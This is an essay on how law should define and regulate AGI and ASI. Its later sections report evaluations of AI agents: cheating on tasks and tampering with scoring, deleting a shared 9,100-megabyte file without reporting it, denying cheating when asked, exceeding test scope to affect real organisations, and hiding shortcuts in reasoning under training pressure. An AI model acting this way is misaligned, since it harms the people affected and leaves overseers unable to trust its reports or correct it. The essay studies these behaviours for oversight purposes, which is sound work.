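Philosophers distinguish regulative rules, which govern things people could do anyway, from constitutive rules, which make new things possible. A speed limit is regulative because people could drive without one, while the rules of chess are constitutive because nobody could put a king in check without them. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle gives the general form of a constitutive rule as "X counts as Y in context C".

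Legal adulthood is a familiar example of a status created by law. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expresses it as two lines of code. A constitutive rule makes someone who is 18 an adult, and a regulative rule then requires adults to pay taxes. A person's legal status changes on their eighteenth birthday without any sudden improvement in their judgement. The status also depends on jurisdiction, since an 18-year-old is an adult in Alberta but a minor in British Columbia.

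Searle contrasts a pocket knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a banknote, which works as money only because people accept it as money. AGI in the capability sense is like the knife, because a model that can write software can do so whether or not anyone agrees to call it AGI. The legal status of "ASI system" in a statute is more like the banknote. If a legislature declared a spam filter to be an ASI system, the filter's owner would have new duties even though the filter could do nothing new.

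Capability and status cannot be fully separated, because some abilities depend on statuses. A system might draft a deed as well as any notary, but it cannot notarise one unless the law lets it. Definitions based on the ability to defeat human authorities face a similar problem, because a government's power rests partly on people's acceptance of it. Whether an AI could bring down a government therefore depends on whether soldiers and officials would keep obeying that government, so the same system might be able to do it in some countries but not others.

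Hindriks and Guala (2015) argue in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* that constitutive rules are not a fundamentally separate kind, because one can derive them from regulative rules by introducing a theoretical term. For example, a legislature could require a charter for any system that passes a certain test, without mentioning ASI. "ASI system" would then be shorthand for a system that passes the test and needs a charter. A defender of the distinction can reply that instructions about who may use a field do not make anyone its owner, because ownership is a right and not an order.

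The outcome of this argument matters little for AI law, because the developer has the same duties either way. But a legal status is still a useful shorthand because it reduces the number of rules needed. If a system can qualify in four ways and ten duties follow, linking each condition directly to each duty takes 40 rules. With a legal status in between, 14 rules are enough, four to define what qualifies and ten to impose the duties. However, a single mistaken classification then triggers all ten duties.

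### Finding a fact and making a declaration

Whether an official recognises a status or creates it depends on how the rule works. Searle distinguishes statements, which are true or false depending on how things already are, from declarations, which make something true by representing it as true. A clerk who records the wrong birth year makes a mistake but does not change the person's age. When the chair of a meeting declares it adjourned, the declaration ends the meeting.

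A law on ASI could either recognise ASI status or create it. If the law covers any system that passes a stated test, a regulator who misreads the results is wrong about whether the system is covered. If it covers any system that the regulator designates, the designation itself confers the status, though a court might later find it unlawful. A murder conviction does both, because it gives the defendant the legal status of a convict and makes a finding, which may be wrong, that they committed murder.

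The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on was supposed to establish, as a matter of fact, whether a system was AGI. Because the panel had no published criteria, a ruling that a system was AGI would in practice have created that status, and only for the purposes of the contract.

A status can also arise without a rule or an authorised body. Searle imagines a group that puts off its decisions until Sally arrives, and so comes to treat her as the boss. AGI could become an informal status in the same way if investors, insurers and officials began to treat a company's announcement as settling whether a system is AGI. One reason to have a formal procedure is that people cannot appeal against an informal status.

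### What a capability definition leaves out

A capability definition can supply the X in Searle's formula by specifying the tasks, the comparison class and the pass mark. Adulthood works smoothly as a legal status because its X is a date of birth, which a registry records years before anyone has much reason to dispute it. Test results are less straightforward because they already depend on several human decisions.

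Searle points out that constitutive rules can build on each other. Certain sounds count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract and the contract as a marriage. Similarly, an answer may count as correct, enough correct answers as a passing score, and a passing score as proof that a system is ASI. Somebody needs the authority to decide doubtful cases at every step, but the criterion "outperforms a well-educated adult" does not specify who has that authority, who hears appeals or who may change the test.

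One could define AGI as whatever a named panel finds to be AGI. That definition would not be purely capability-based, because two systems with identical abilities could receive different verdicts if the panel's membership changed between hearings.

Aguilera Briones built a framework around this gap. The framework scores definitions on five criteria, then separately audits the institutions behind them. The criteria measure how well a definition would work for public rulings, so a low score does not mean the definition is wrong about intelligence.

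- **Testability:** competent judges could run a test and agree on the result.
- **Generality:** the definition requires a broad range of abilities fixed in advance, or success in conditions for which nobody prepared the system.
- **Autonomy:** the definition makes clear whether a system must act on its own. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Comparison:** the standard, such as a particular group of people, is precise enough to test against.
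- **Stability:** changes apply only to future results, and people can still interpret the old ones.

| Approach and example scored | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (a composite wording) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work (OpenAI Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Capability levels (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
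| Human mental tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills (Chollet and ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position is that no shared definition is possible or desirable. It scores low on testability and has no other scores because there is nothing in it to test.

The framework also explains why the claim that AGI is already here held only under a performance definition, which lets supporters of the claim choose the tasks. They compare current systems with a well-educated adult, a demanding standard that Hendrycks and colleagues also use in their test battery, but they apply it to a lenient selection of tasks, without requiring a match across all ten of the battery's abilities.

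The performance definition certifies AGI most readily and has the worst scores in the table. Those scores are weaker evidence against the approach than they seem, because Aguilera Briones assembled the definition from recurring phrases and nobody had proposed that exact wording. A composite with no task list was bound to score badly, and a supporter who published a fixed list in advance would do better. The last column, stability, is more useful for legislators. No approach scores high on it, but a statute could provide stability by naming one version of a test and requiring a public vote to replace that version.

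A single author assigned all these scores. No independent raters have checked them, and other raters might well disagree. For example, the author rated the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues high on testability, which under the framework's rules requires a result that others can in principle reproduce. Since graders can reach different AGI Scores, another rater could reasonably mark it "partial".

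### Who controls the definition

The separate audit covers the questions about authorship, interest, certification and revision that Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition. It also covers whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict. It records the answers but does not score them.

The audit shows differences between company safety rules that the term "self-regulation" would obscure. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under its Preparedness Framework, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic's policy adds risk reports, a public record of changes and a stated aim of independent outside review.

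Aguilera Briones says a country has "definitional sovereignty" if its institutions can write or contest a definition, certify or refuse to certify that a system meets it, and revise it under public accountability. A country without these abilities is a "definition-taker". It may run its own data centres and still regulate "general" AI according to a threshold that a foreign company set and can change.

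Most countries are in roughly this position. Aguilera Briones cites an index of nineteen Latin American countries that together produce about 6.6 per cent of world output but receive only 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI. These countries cannot easily build rival laboratories, but they could afford a small team to examine imported tests, document where they fail local needs and advise the government to reject particular changes. They could also join the bodies that write the standards.

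Shared definitions let a company test a system once and let regulators compare results across borders. Aguilera Briones accepts these benefits and objects only to adopting a standard without the means to question it. Setting the definition domestically would not be enough either, because a national champion or a security ministry can capture a definition as easily as a foreign company can.

Each country's right to refuse a revised definition is harder to apply to ASI than to ordinary procurement. A developer can move to the country with the most lenient definition, and a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would then fail. For risks that cross borders, a small country probably gains more from helping to write a common threshold than from being able to reject it.

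A sceptic can apply the audit to Aguilera Briones, who also chose contestable criteria and would benefit professionally if governments adopted them. Aguilera Briones discloses this interest and replies that the framework never certifies any system as AGI, so its author has no stake in a particular system passing. This answers the charge of hypocrisy but, as Aguilera Briones concedes, does not show that the five criteria are the right ones.

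### Whether the dispute can ever end

Disputes about words can continue because people lack evidence or because they value different things. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that disputes about concepts such as art and democracy continue for the second reason. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points, official judges or fixed season. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call it the champion. They argue as much about what playing well means as about which team plays best.

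Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept must refer to a valued achievement. That achievement must be complex, open to descriptions that rank its parts differently, and able to change in unpredictable ways. People who use the concept must recognise that others dispute their usage. They must all accept the authority of some original example, and their rivalry must plausibly help to preserve or improve what that example achieved.

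AGI meets most of these conditions. Companies treat it as an achievement, and researchers disagree about whether learning, breadth or paid work matters most. The condition that is harder to meet is having an original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and Hendrycks and colleagues rely on it, but Legg and Hutter's measure makes no reference to humans. Aguilera Briones leaves this question open. ASI meets the conditions less well, because people who want to ban it don't treat it as a valued achievement.

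Bowker (2026) points out in *When I say essentially contested concept* that not every contested concept is essentially contested. Gallie himself considered that disputants might merely be using one word for several things. This seems to explain the disagreement over AGI at least as well as essential contestability does. ARC Prize could call its goal "human-level learning efficiency" and OpenAI could call its own "automation of most paid work", and neither would need to change its research.

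*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes companies' definitions of AGI as political instruments and argues that AGI is better understood as a contested area of research than as a milestone that the "winning" vendor can declare. On this view, more test results will not end the dispute, because companies are competing partly for the right to use the word and the prestige it carries.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, would have researchers give up the goal. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

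- People assume that they agree because they use the same term.
- Vague concepts encourage bad experiments and claims that nobody can refute.
- Technical language hides political and ethical choices.
- Money, luck or fashion selects goals that have little merit.
- The promise of a "general" system lets developers put off deciding what it is for.
- The people affected, and experts from other fields, have too little say.

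They recommend specific goals, many of them, and a wider group of people to choose them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject the idea that a better definition would avoid the traps, though they concede that the Levels of AGI framework goes some way toward doing so. They reject it partly because AGI appeals to people as a single unifying goal, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them. Even a benchmark designed to broaden research, such as ARC-AGI, can become another leaderboard for companies to top.

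### The case for a stipulated threshold

These arguments concern what researchers should aim for. A regulator needs to know which systems to inspect, and Gallie's example suggests how to settle that. Gallie created an endless dispute by imagining a championship without the points, officials and last day of the season that real ones have. In a real championship, these determine the winner even if supporters of another team insist that it played the best football.

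A legislature can stipulate that a system counts as regulated "for the purposes of this Act" if it meets listed conditions. The law already handles other disputed concepts this way. In medical education, which is Bowker's subject, teachers argue about what "competence" means, yet regulators still license doctors. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the view that disagreement about privacy is healthy because it lets the concept adapt. Privacy laws still work because they define narrower terms such as "personal data". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also demand specificity, which a stipulated threshold provides better than a promise to regulate AGI when it arrives.

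Any legal threshold will misclassify some cases. A voting age of 18 excludes some 17-year-olds who are more mature than some 19-year-olds, and countries accept this because a few such errors do little harm. Missing one dangerous AI system could do far more harm, so regulators need the power to designate systems that fall below the threshold, as the European Commission can, and developers need a way to contest their classification.

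The category's name also matters. If a statute's category is named "AGI", companies may advertise a regulatory finding as a scientific achievement, and the public may assume that a system found not to be AGI is safe. A neutral name such as "Category 3 system" would have the same legal effect and attract less publicity.

Stipulation moves the argument from the meaning of AGI to the choice of number. That argument is easier to settle because legislators can weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed danger, vote on a number, and change it later, whereas they can't decide what intelligence is by voting.

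### Superiority and the ability to govern

So far, the people who certify, hear appeals and revise have been able to understand what they are judging. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that citizens can follow officials' reasons, recognise abuses of power and judge officials' records because both have roughly the same kind of mind.

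Rost tests the assumption on a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking compliance with treaties. A constitution restricts its powers, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost also assumes it is at least trying to do its job, and compares it with existing institutions on six requirements.

| Requirement | Existing example | Problem with a superintelligent authority | Kind of failure |
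|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its work or be sure of enforcing sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Roman dictators | It must accept limits that it could overcome | Depends on technical progress |
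| Non-domination | European Commission | People cannot effectively contest its decisions | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest effective level) | National parliaments' objections to EU drafts | Its success attracts ever more powers | Structural, better design may help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural, better design may help |

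Rost thinks better institutions might solve the problems of subsidiarity and resilience, because courts could enforce the limits of the system's mandate and several systems could check one another. Legitimacy is a harder problem. In Wisconsin, defendants could not see how the sentencing algorithm worked because its developer treated it as a trade secret, which disclosure would have fixed. But a superintelligence might disclose everything and still reason in ways no person could follow, and existing theory does not explain what would justify its decisions to the people they affect.

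Non-domination comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if they never use it. A superintelligence with such power would therefore dominate people even if it were kind. The usual remedy is to reform the institution that holds the power, but a superintelligence's power would come from its greater ability, and nobody has worked out what it would mean to contest the decisions of something so much more capable.

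Rost observes that the safeguards fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still compare inflation with the target, question its governor and appoint a new one. Each safeguard compensates for weaknesses in the others, but all of them require overseers who can judge the bank's work independently. If overseers lose that ability, most of the safeguards fail at once.

Parents are a possible counterexample, since small children cannot follow their reasons and few people consider parental authority illegitimate. But other adults can judge how parents behave, and the children grow up, neither of which would be true for people under a superintelligence. Another objection is that authority can rest on results, as when patients trust a surgeon whose methods they do not understand. Rost takes this seriously but replies that a superintelligence could influence the measures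 people use to judge it, whereas surgeons can seldom manipulate survival rates.

Rost also considers the objection that his argument is circular because he took the six requirements largely from democratic theory and then applied them to something no citizen can understand. He replies that the requirements give varied results for existing institutions, so they do not condemn everything. A more serious circularity is in his definition of a "radical" gap in ability, which is one where overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work. It is then true almost by definition that these safeguards fail under a radical gap, and the open question is which systems would create one.

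Definitions of ASI differ in what they imply about human control. If ASI means a system that can defeat human authorities, then their inability to control it by force is part of the definition and can't be cited as a discovery about ASI. The organised-effort definition implies that no group of experts could match the system's work, though they might still be able to check it. For example, anyone with a proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician could have found. A definition that only requires the system to be better than the best individual implies even less, because an oversight body can have many members, good tools and the power to cut off electricity.

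None of these definitions determines who has the right to govern. Rost uses the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring authority from expertise. For example, a surgeon knows far more than the patient but still needs the patient's consent.

Rost's case also reverses the arrangement in most AI law, in which people govern the system. The same weakness can appear under that usual arrangement, well before ASI. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) measures AI agents against the people who govern a particular project, so an agent can surpass them one task at a time. An agent can also outpace its reviewers without being cleverer than they are. If it makes 200 changes a day and they can check 40, four-fifths go unchecked. The relevant comparison for oversight is therefore with the overseers, not with the median adult or the world's best expert.

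A legal status can help because officials can confer it without understanding how a system thinks. They can base it on the amount of computation used in training, or on a developer's refusal of an inspection. But a status binds only those who accept it or can be forced to comply, and a system able to defeat the authorities might fall into neither group. The duties that come with the status therefore have to apply to developers and owners, and begin while they can still switch the system off.

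## What capability definitions can show about alignment

A capability-based definition of AGI describes what a system can do, while alignment concerns what the system tends to do when it has a choice and whether that matches what its developers and overseers intend. Abilities do not determine goals, so two systems could earn the same AGI score even if one followed instructions and the other routinely broke them. Officials who can order a developer to switch a system off therefore cannot tell from an AGI verdict alone which systems are likely to need it.

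This argument has three premises, and people have objected to all of them.

### Whether abilities fix goals

The premise that abilities do not determine goals comes from Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to reach an end. A brilliant chemist, for example, could use the same skills to develop vaccines or nerve gas.

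The "almost" allows for a few exceptions. For example, a system cannot pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a system that aimed to make itself less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers object more fundamentally that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, so a sufficiently intelligent system would become good. Both claims are contested, and even if they are true, a system might design weapons long before it understood ethics.

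The thesis concerns what is possible, not what training usually produces, so capable systems might still behave better or worse in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some evidence on this from its cybersecurity tests, in which it counts a shortcut as cheating if the rules ban it or it falls outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates, from 475 runs per model, that hardly changed over three successive models: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relation between a model's capability and its propensity to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI thinks training techniques substantially shape the behaviour, "and not just raw capability".

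Even if the AGI score correlated strongly with alignment, it would not measure alignment. The correlation would result from how companies currently train models, and a new training method could reverse it.

### Following intentions as a skill

A better objection to the premise that alignment differs from capability is that understanding what people want is itself a demanding capability. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. In those cases it did not do what the testers intended, but a more capable model might have. On this view, a good enough test of AGI would also test alignment.

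Following an intention involves working out what it is and then acting on it. Capability is necessary for alignment with complicated intentions because they are hard to work out, but it is not sufficient. A con artist, for example, understands exactly what the victim wants but does not try to provide it.

Testers can partly separate misunderstanding from disobedience by stating the rules explicitly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent under the original instructions to 8.5 per cent under the strictest, although four models cheated more when told not to. Misunderstanding could explain much of the original rate, but it is a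 poor explanation for the cheating that remained. The warning also gave the models a reason to comply, so the fall cannot be attributed to better understanding alone.

The same experiment also suggests that capability tests measure more than what a system can do. Under the original instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Using the pass rate to measure hacking skill would have overestimated that skill by more than half. Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before, and *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that METR tried and failed to measure how long Sol could work on software tasks by itself. A model that held back during a test would instead score below its ability. Capability scores therefore partly reflect a model's propensities, but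 evaluators have to remove that effect as an error, so it is useless as a measure of alignment.

### What Gray Swan's cheating rates measure

Evaluators have to test for propensity separately. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models, working as an agent, cheated to complete ordinary tasks.

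| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one cheat in 100 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is calculated by treating the tasks as independent. It shows why a rate below 1 per cent can still be a concern for a company that gives an agent hundreds of tasks a day.

These differences would be hard to predict from capability scores. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon scored within five points of Astra, yet every Gemini 4 model in Gray Swan's results cheated at least ten times as often as Astra.

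The test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and each model attempts every scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

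Five attempts at each of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, so Astra's 0.8 per cent corresponds to one cheating run, Fable's 4.1 to about five and Neon's 8.0 to ten. If Astra and Fable were equally prone to cheat, six cheating runs would split at least as unevenly as one to five about a fifth of the time, so the gap between them may be due to chance. A split at least as uneven as one to ten would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times, so the gap between Astra and Neon is probably real. Both calculations treat the runs as independent, but repeated attempts at one scenario tend to have the same outcome, so the evidence for real differences is weaker than these calculations suggest.

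An average over scenarios can also hide different patterns of cheating. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, and so would a model that cheated in one of every five attempts in five scenarios and never in the other 20. The first has a specific fault that its developer might fix, while the second is unreliable in several situations.

The rate does not measure how much harm the cheating would do, because a run counts the same whether the agent altered a score or destroyed someone's work. It also covers only some kinds of misbehaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. Its classifier labelled 6.0 per cent as reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks without doing what the task was for, and 43.4 per cent as "overeagerness".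 Gray Swan's definition is broader than the classifier's reward hacking category, since it would count deleting a colleague's file, but it would still miss many of the reports.

A cheating rate measured in agents working alone also does not carry over to groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. An evaluator who tested one copy of an agent could therefore misjudge the behaviour of a thousand copies as badly as their ability.

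The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that minor cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. This view has some support. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to distrust a model with important work. But a low rate is not enough reason to trust it, because a model that never cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios might still cheat on harder work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that misalignment is more common and more visible on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

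### When inability is evidence of safety

Capability evidence supports one inference about safety. If a system cannot cause a particular harm, it will not do so, whatever its goals. This inference is very useful when nobody has a reliable way to inspect those goals. However, evidence that a system could cause a harm does not show that it will.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this inference. Its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also includes claims about how well aligned the models are and how well Anthropic's safeguards would work if the models were misaligned.

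METR staff reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the public version left out.

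The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Still, outside experts with access to private information found the case from inability more convincing than the case from good behaviour. This matters because the case from inability weakens as models become more capable.

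Evaluators already struggle to show that a model lacks a capability. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, partly from other evidence, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier, had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

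A model can also gain abilities after the test without further training. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a customer can add tools or run more copies. Evidence that a system cannot do something therefore applies only to the system as tested, with the software and access it had then.

METR's time horizons show how thin the margin can be. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 40 hours, and a model's 50 per cent horizon is 10 hours. The project looks well out of reach. But it is only two doublings beyond the horizon, and with a slope of 0.7 the formula for the probability of success gives

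1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.4)) ≈ 20 per cent

One attempt in five would succeed. The project would have to be about 95 times as long as the horizon for the chance of success to fall below 1 per cent. If horizons doubled every six months, the successors of a model with a 1 per cent chance would reach 20 per cent in a little over two years. A claim of safety depends on which tasks a model would hardly ever complete, but a horizon describes those it can complete fairly often.

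The sensible response is to attach an end date to the evidence. Anthropic partly did this in an earlier report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and extended that finding to future models only within a stated scope. Anthropic's 2026 report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, in which case even a short extension could be too long.

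### When a measure stops tracking its target

As systems become more capable, overseers will be less able to rely on evidence that a system cannot cause harm. They will depend more on alignment observables, which are measurable signs of whether a system does what people intend. Examples include how often a model cheats and the reasoning it writes before it answers, which can reveal shortcuts it is about to take.

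Such an observable can fail. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then penalizes shortcuts during training, both in the model's actions and in its written reasoning. Afterwards the model still takes 38 shortcuts but mentions only 10. Anyone judging it by its reasoning would see mentioned shortcuts fall by two-thirds, although unmentioned ones had risen from 10 to 28.

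When training penalises a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Developers who want to keep written reasoning as evidence therefore have good reason not to penalise its content.

The same problem affects capability tests, but the consequences are milder. A model trained on leaked exam questions scores too high, and testing it on new questions will reveal the error. When training targets a sign of misalignment, the sign can disappear while the behaviour continues, so evaluators lose the evidence they would have used to discover the mistake.

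Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may be honest mistakes, since models that admitted an action often described it as allowed.

Tests are better when cheating leaves a record. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that evaluators usually rely on people or other AI models to spot reward hacking, and that both can be unreliable. The benchmark instead builds detectable opportunities to cheat into its tasks, so software can identify each case. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. These precautions help only while developers do not train against the results, and a law that set a maximum cheating rate on a known test would give every developer a strong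 reason to do so.

### Scheming and loss of control in a Senate bill

The 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal is an attempt to write alignment into law. Its testing programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include "scheming behavior" and a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system acting against its instructions, breaking its operators' rules, going beyond the scope they intended or pursuing goals they did not intend. Scheming behavior means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives.

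Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a real case to which these terms can be applied. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic applies to general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

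Those nine runs clearly fit the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, but so does a chatbot writing 300 words when its user asked for 200, because it has acted contrary to its instructions. That part of the definition doesn't require harm, persistence or resistance to correction. Data on how often "loss of control" occurred would therefore consist mostly of trivial errors, with serious intrusions mixed in.

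It is much harder to tell whether the nine runs involved scheming, because deception depends on what the system was trying to do. A model that wrongly describes its conduct as permitted might be deceiving its operators or might have misunderstood the rules, and AISI could not always tell which. Developers can also misjudge causes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. The word "true" adds to the difficulty, since there is no reliable record of a model's real objectives to compare with its stated ones.

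The bill's broad wording does limited harm because these terms guide data collection and do not create crimes. A later statute that attached penalties to them would need a more operational definition. It could cover a system that takes an action its operator has expressly forbidden and then reports that it did not. Inspectors could check the action and the report against written instructions and activity logs without deciding what the system believed. This definition would miss deception by omission and include some honest mistakes, but inspectors would usually agree on which cases met it.

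### What a threshold needs beside a capability score

A rough calculation shows what information an official would need in order to judge the risk of a particular harm:

expected incidents per year = *N* × *o* × *q* × *s* × (1 − *m*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Tasks the system performs in a year | 1,000,000 |
| *o* | Share of tasks that offer an opportunity for the harm | 0.1% |
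| *q* | Share of opportunities that the system takes (propensity) | 0.8% |
| *s* | Share of attempts that would succeed without safeguards (capability) | 50% |
| *m* | Share of otherwise successful attempts that safeguards stop | 90% |

With these values, the result is 0.4, or about two incidents every five years. The inference from inability is the case where *s* is zero, which makes the result zero whatever the other values. If *s* rises to 100 per cent while *q* stays the same, the expected number of incidents doubles. CyberScoop makes a similar point about AISI's findings, saying that a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models learn to cheat more effectively. The factors can depend on one another, since a more capable system may be harder for safeguards to stop.

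A capability score supplies only *s*, so a threshold for serious harm should also require evidence about propensity, access and safeguards. It should keep the results separate. If a law averaged them, a developer could offset a high cheating rate with good scores on other measures.

Legislators should understand before they choose a number that propensity tests can show misbehaviour is uncommon but cannot easily show it is extremely rare. If a system never cheats in *n* independent tests, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A perfect result in 125 runs therefore rules out only rates above roughly 2.4 per cent. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, all realistic enough that the system behaved as it would outside the test. For harms so serious that even one case in 10,000 opportunities is too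 many, a regulator has to rely mainly on the system being unable to cause them or, once it is able, on safeguards. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the means of detecting loss of control have not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If so, relying on safeguards has a serious weakness.

The threshold should also specify test conditions, which matter as much for propensity as for capability. Dreadnode's results varied fourfold depending on the instructions, and Vaid's varied far more depending on what agents had seen their teammates do. Evaluators should test with the instructions, tools and group size that customers will use, then repeat the tests under less favourable conditions.

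Someone other than the developer needs to run or check these tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. A common procedure for several developers seems feasible, since four companies took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally earlier in the year, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. Publication would also need a rule, because leading laboratories consistently report capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank, according to a Stanford finding cited in *The perilous state of frontier AI*.

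Company safety rules already link precautions to particular abilities, and a law could use the same abilities to decide when a developer must provide evidence about a model's behaviour. Below the threshold, the developer would only have to show that the model lacks the ability. Above it, the developer would have to report how often the model cheats, with margins of error, and provide evidence that the safeguards work and results from at least one test it had never used in training. Approval would expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the developer changed the model, gave it new tools or greatly increased the number of copies.
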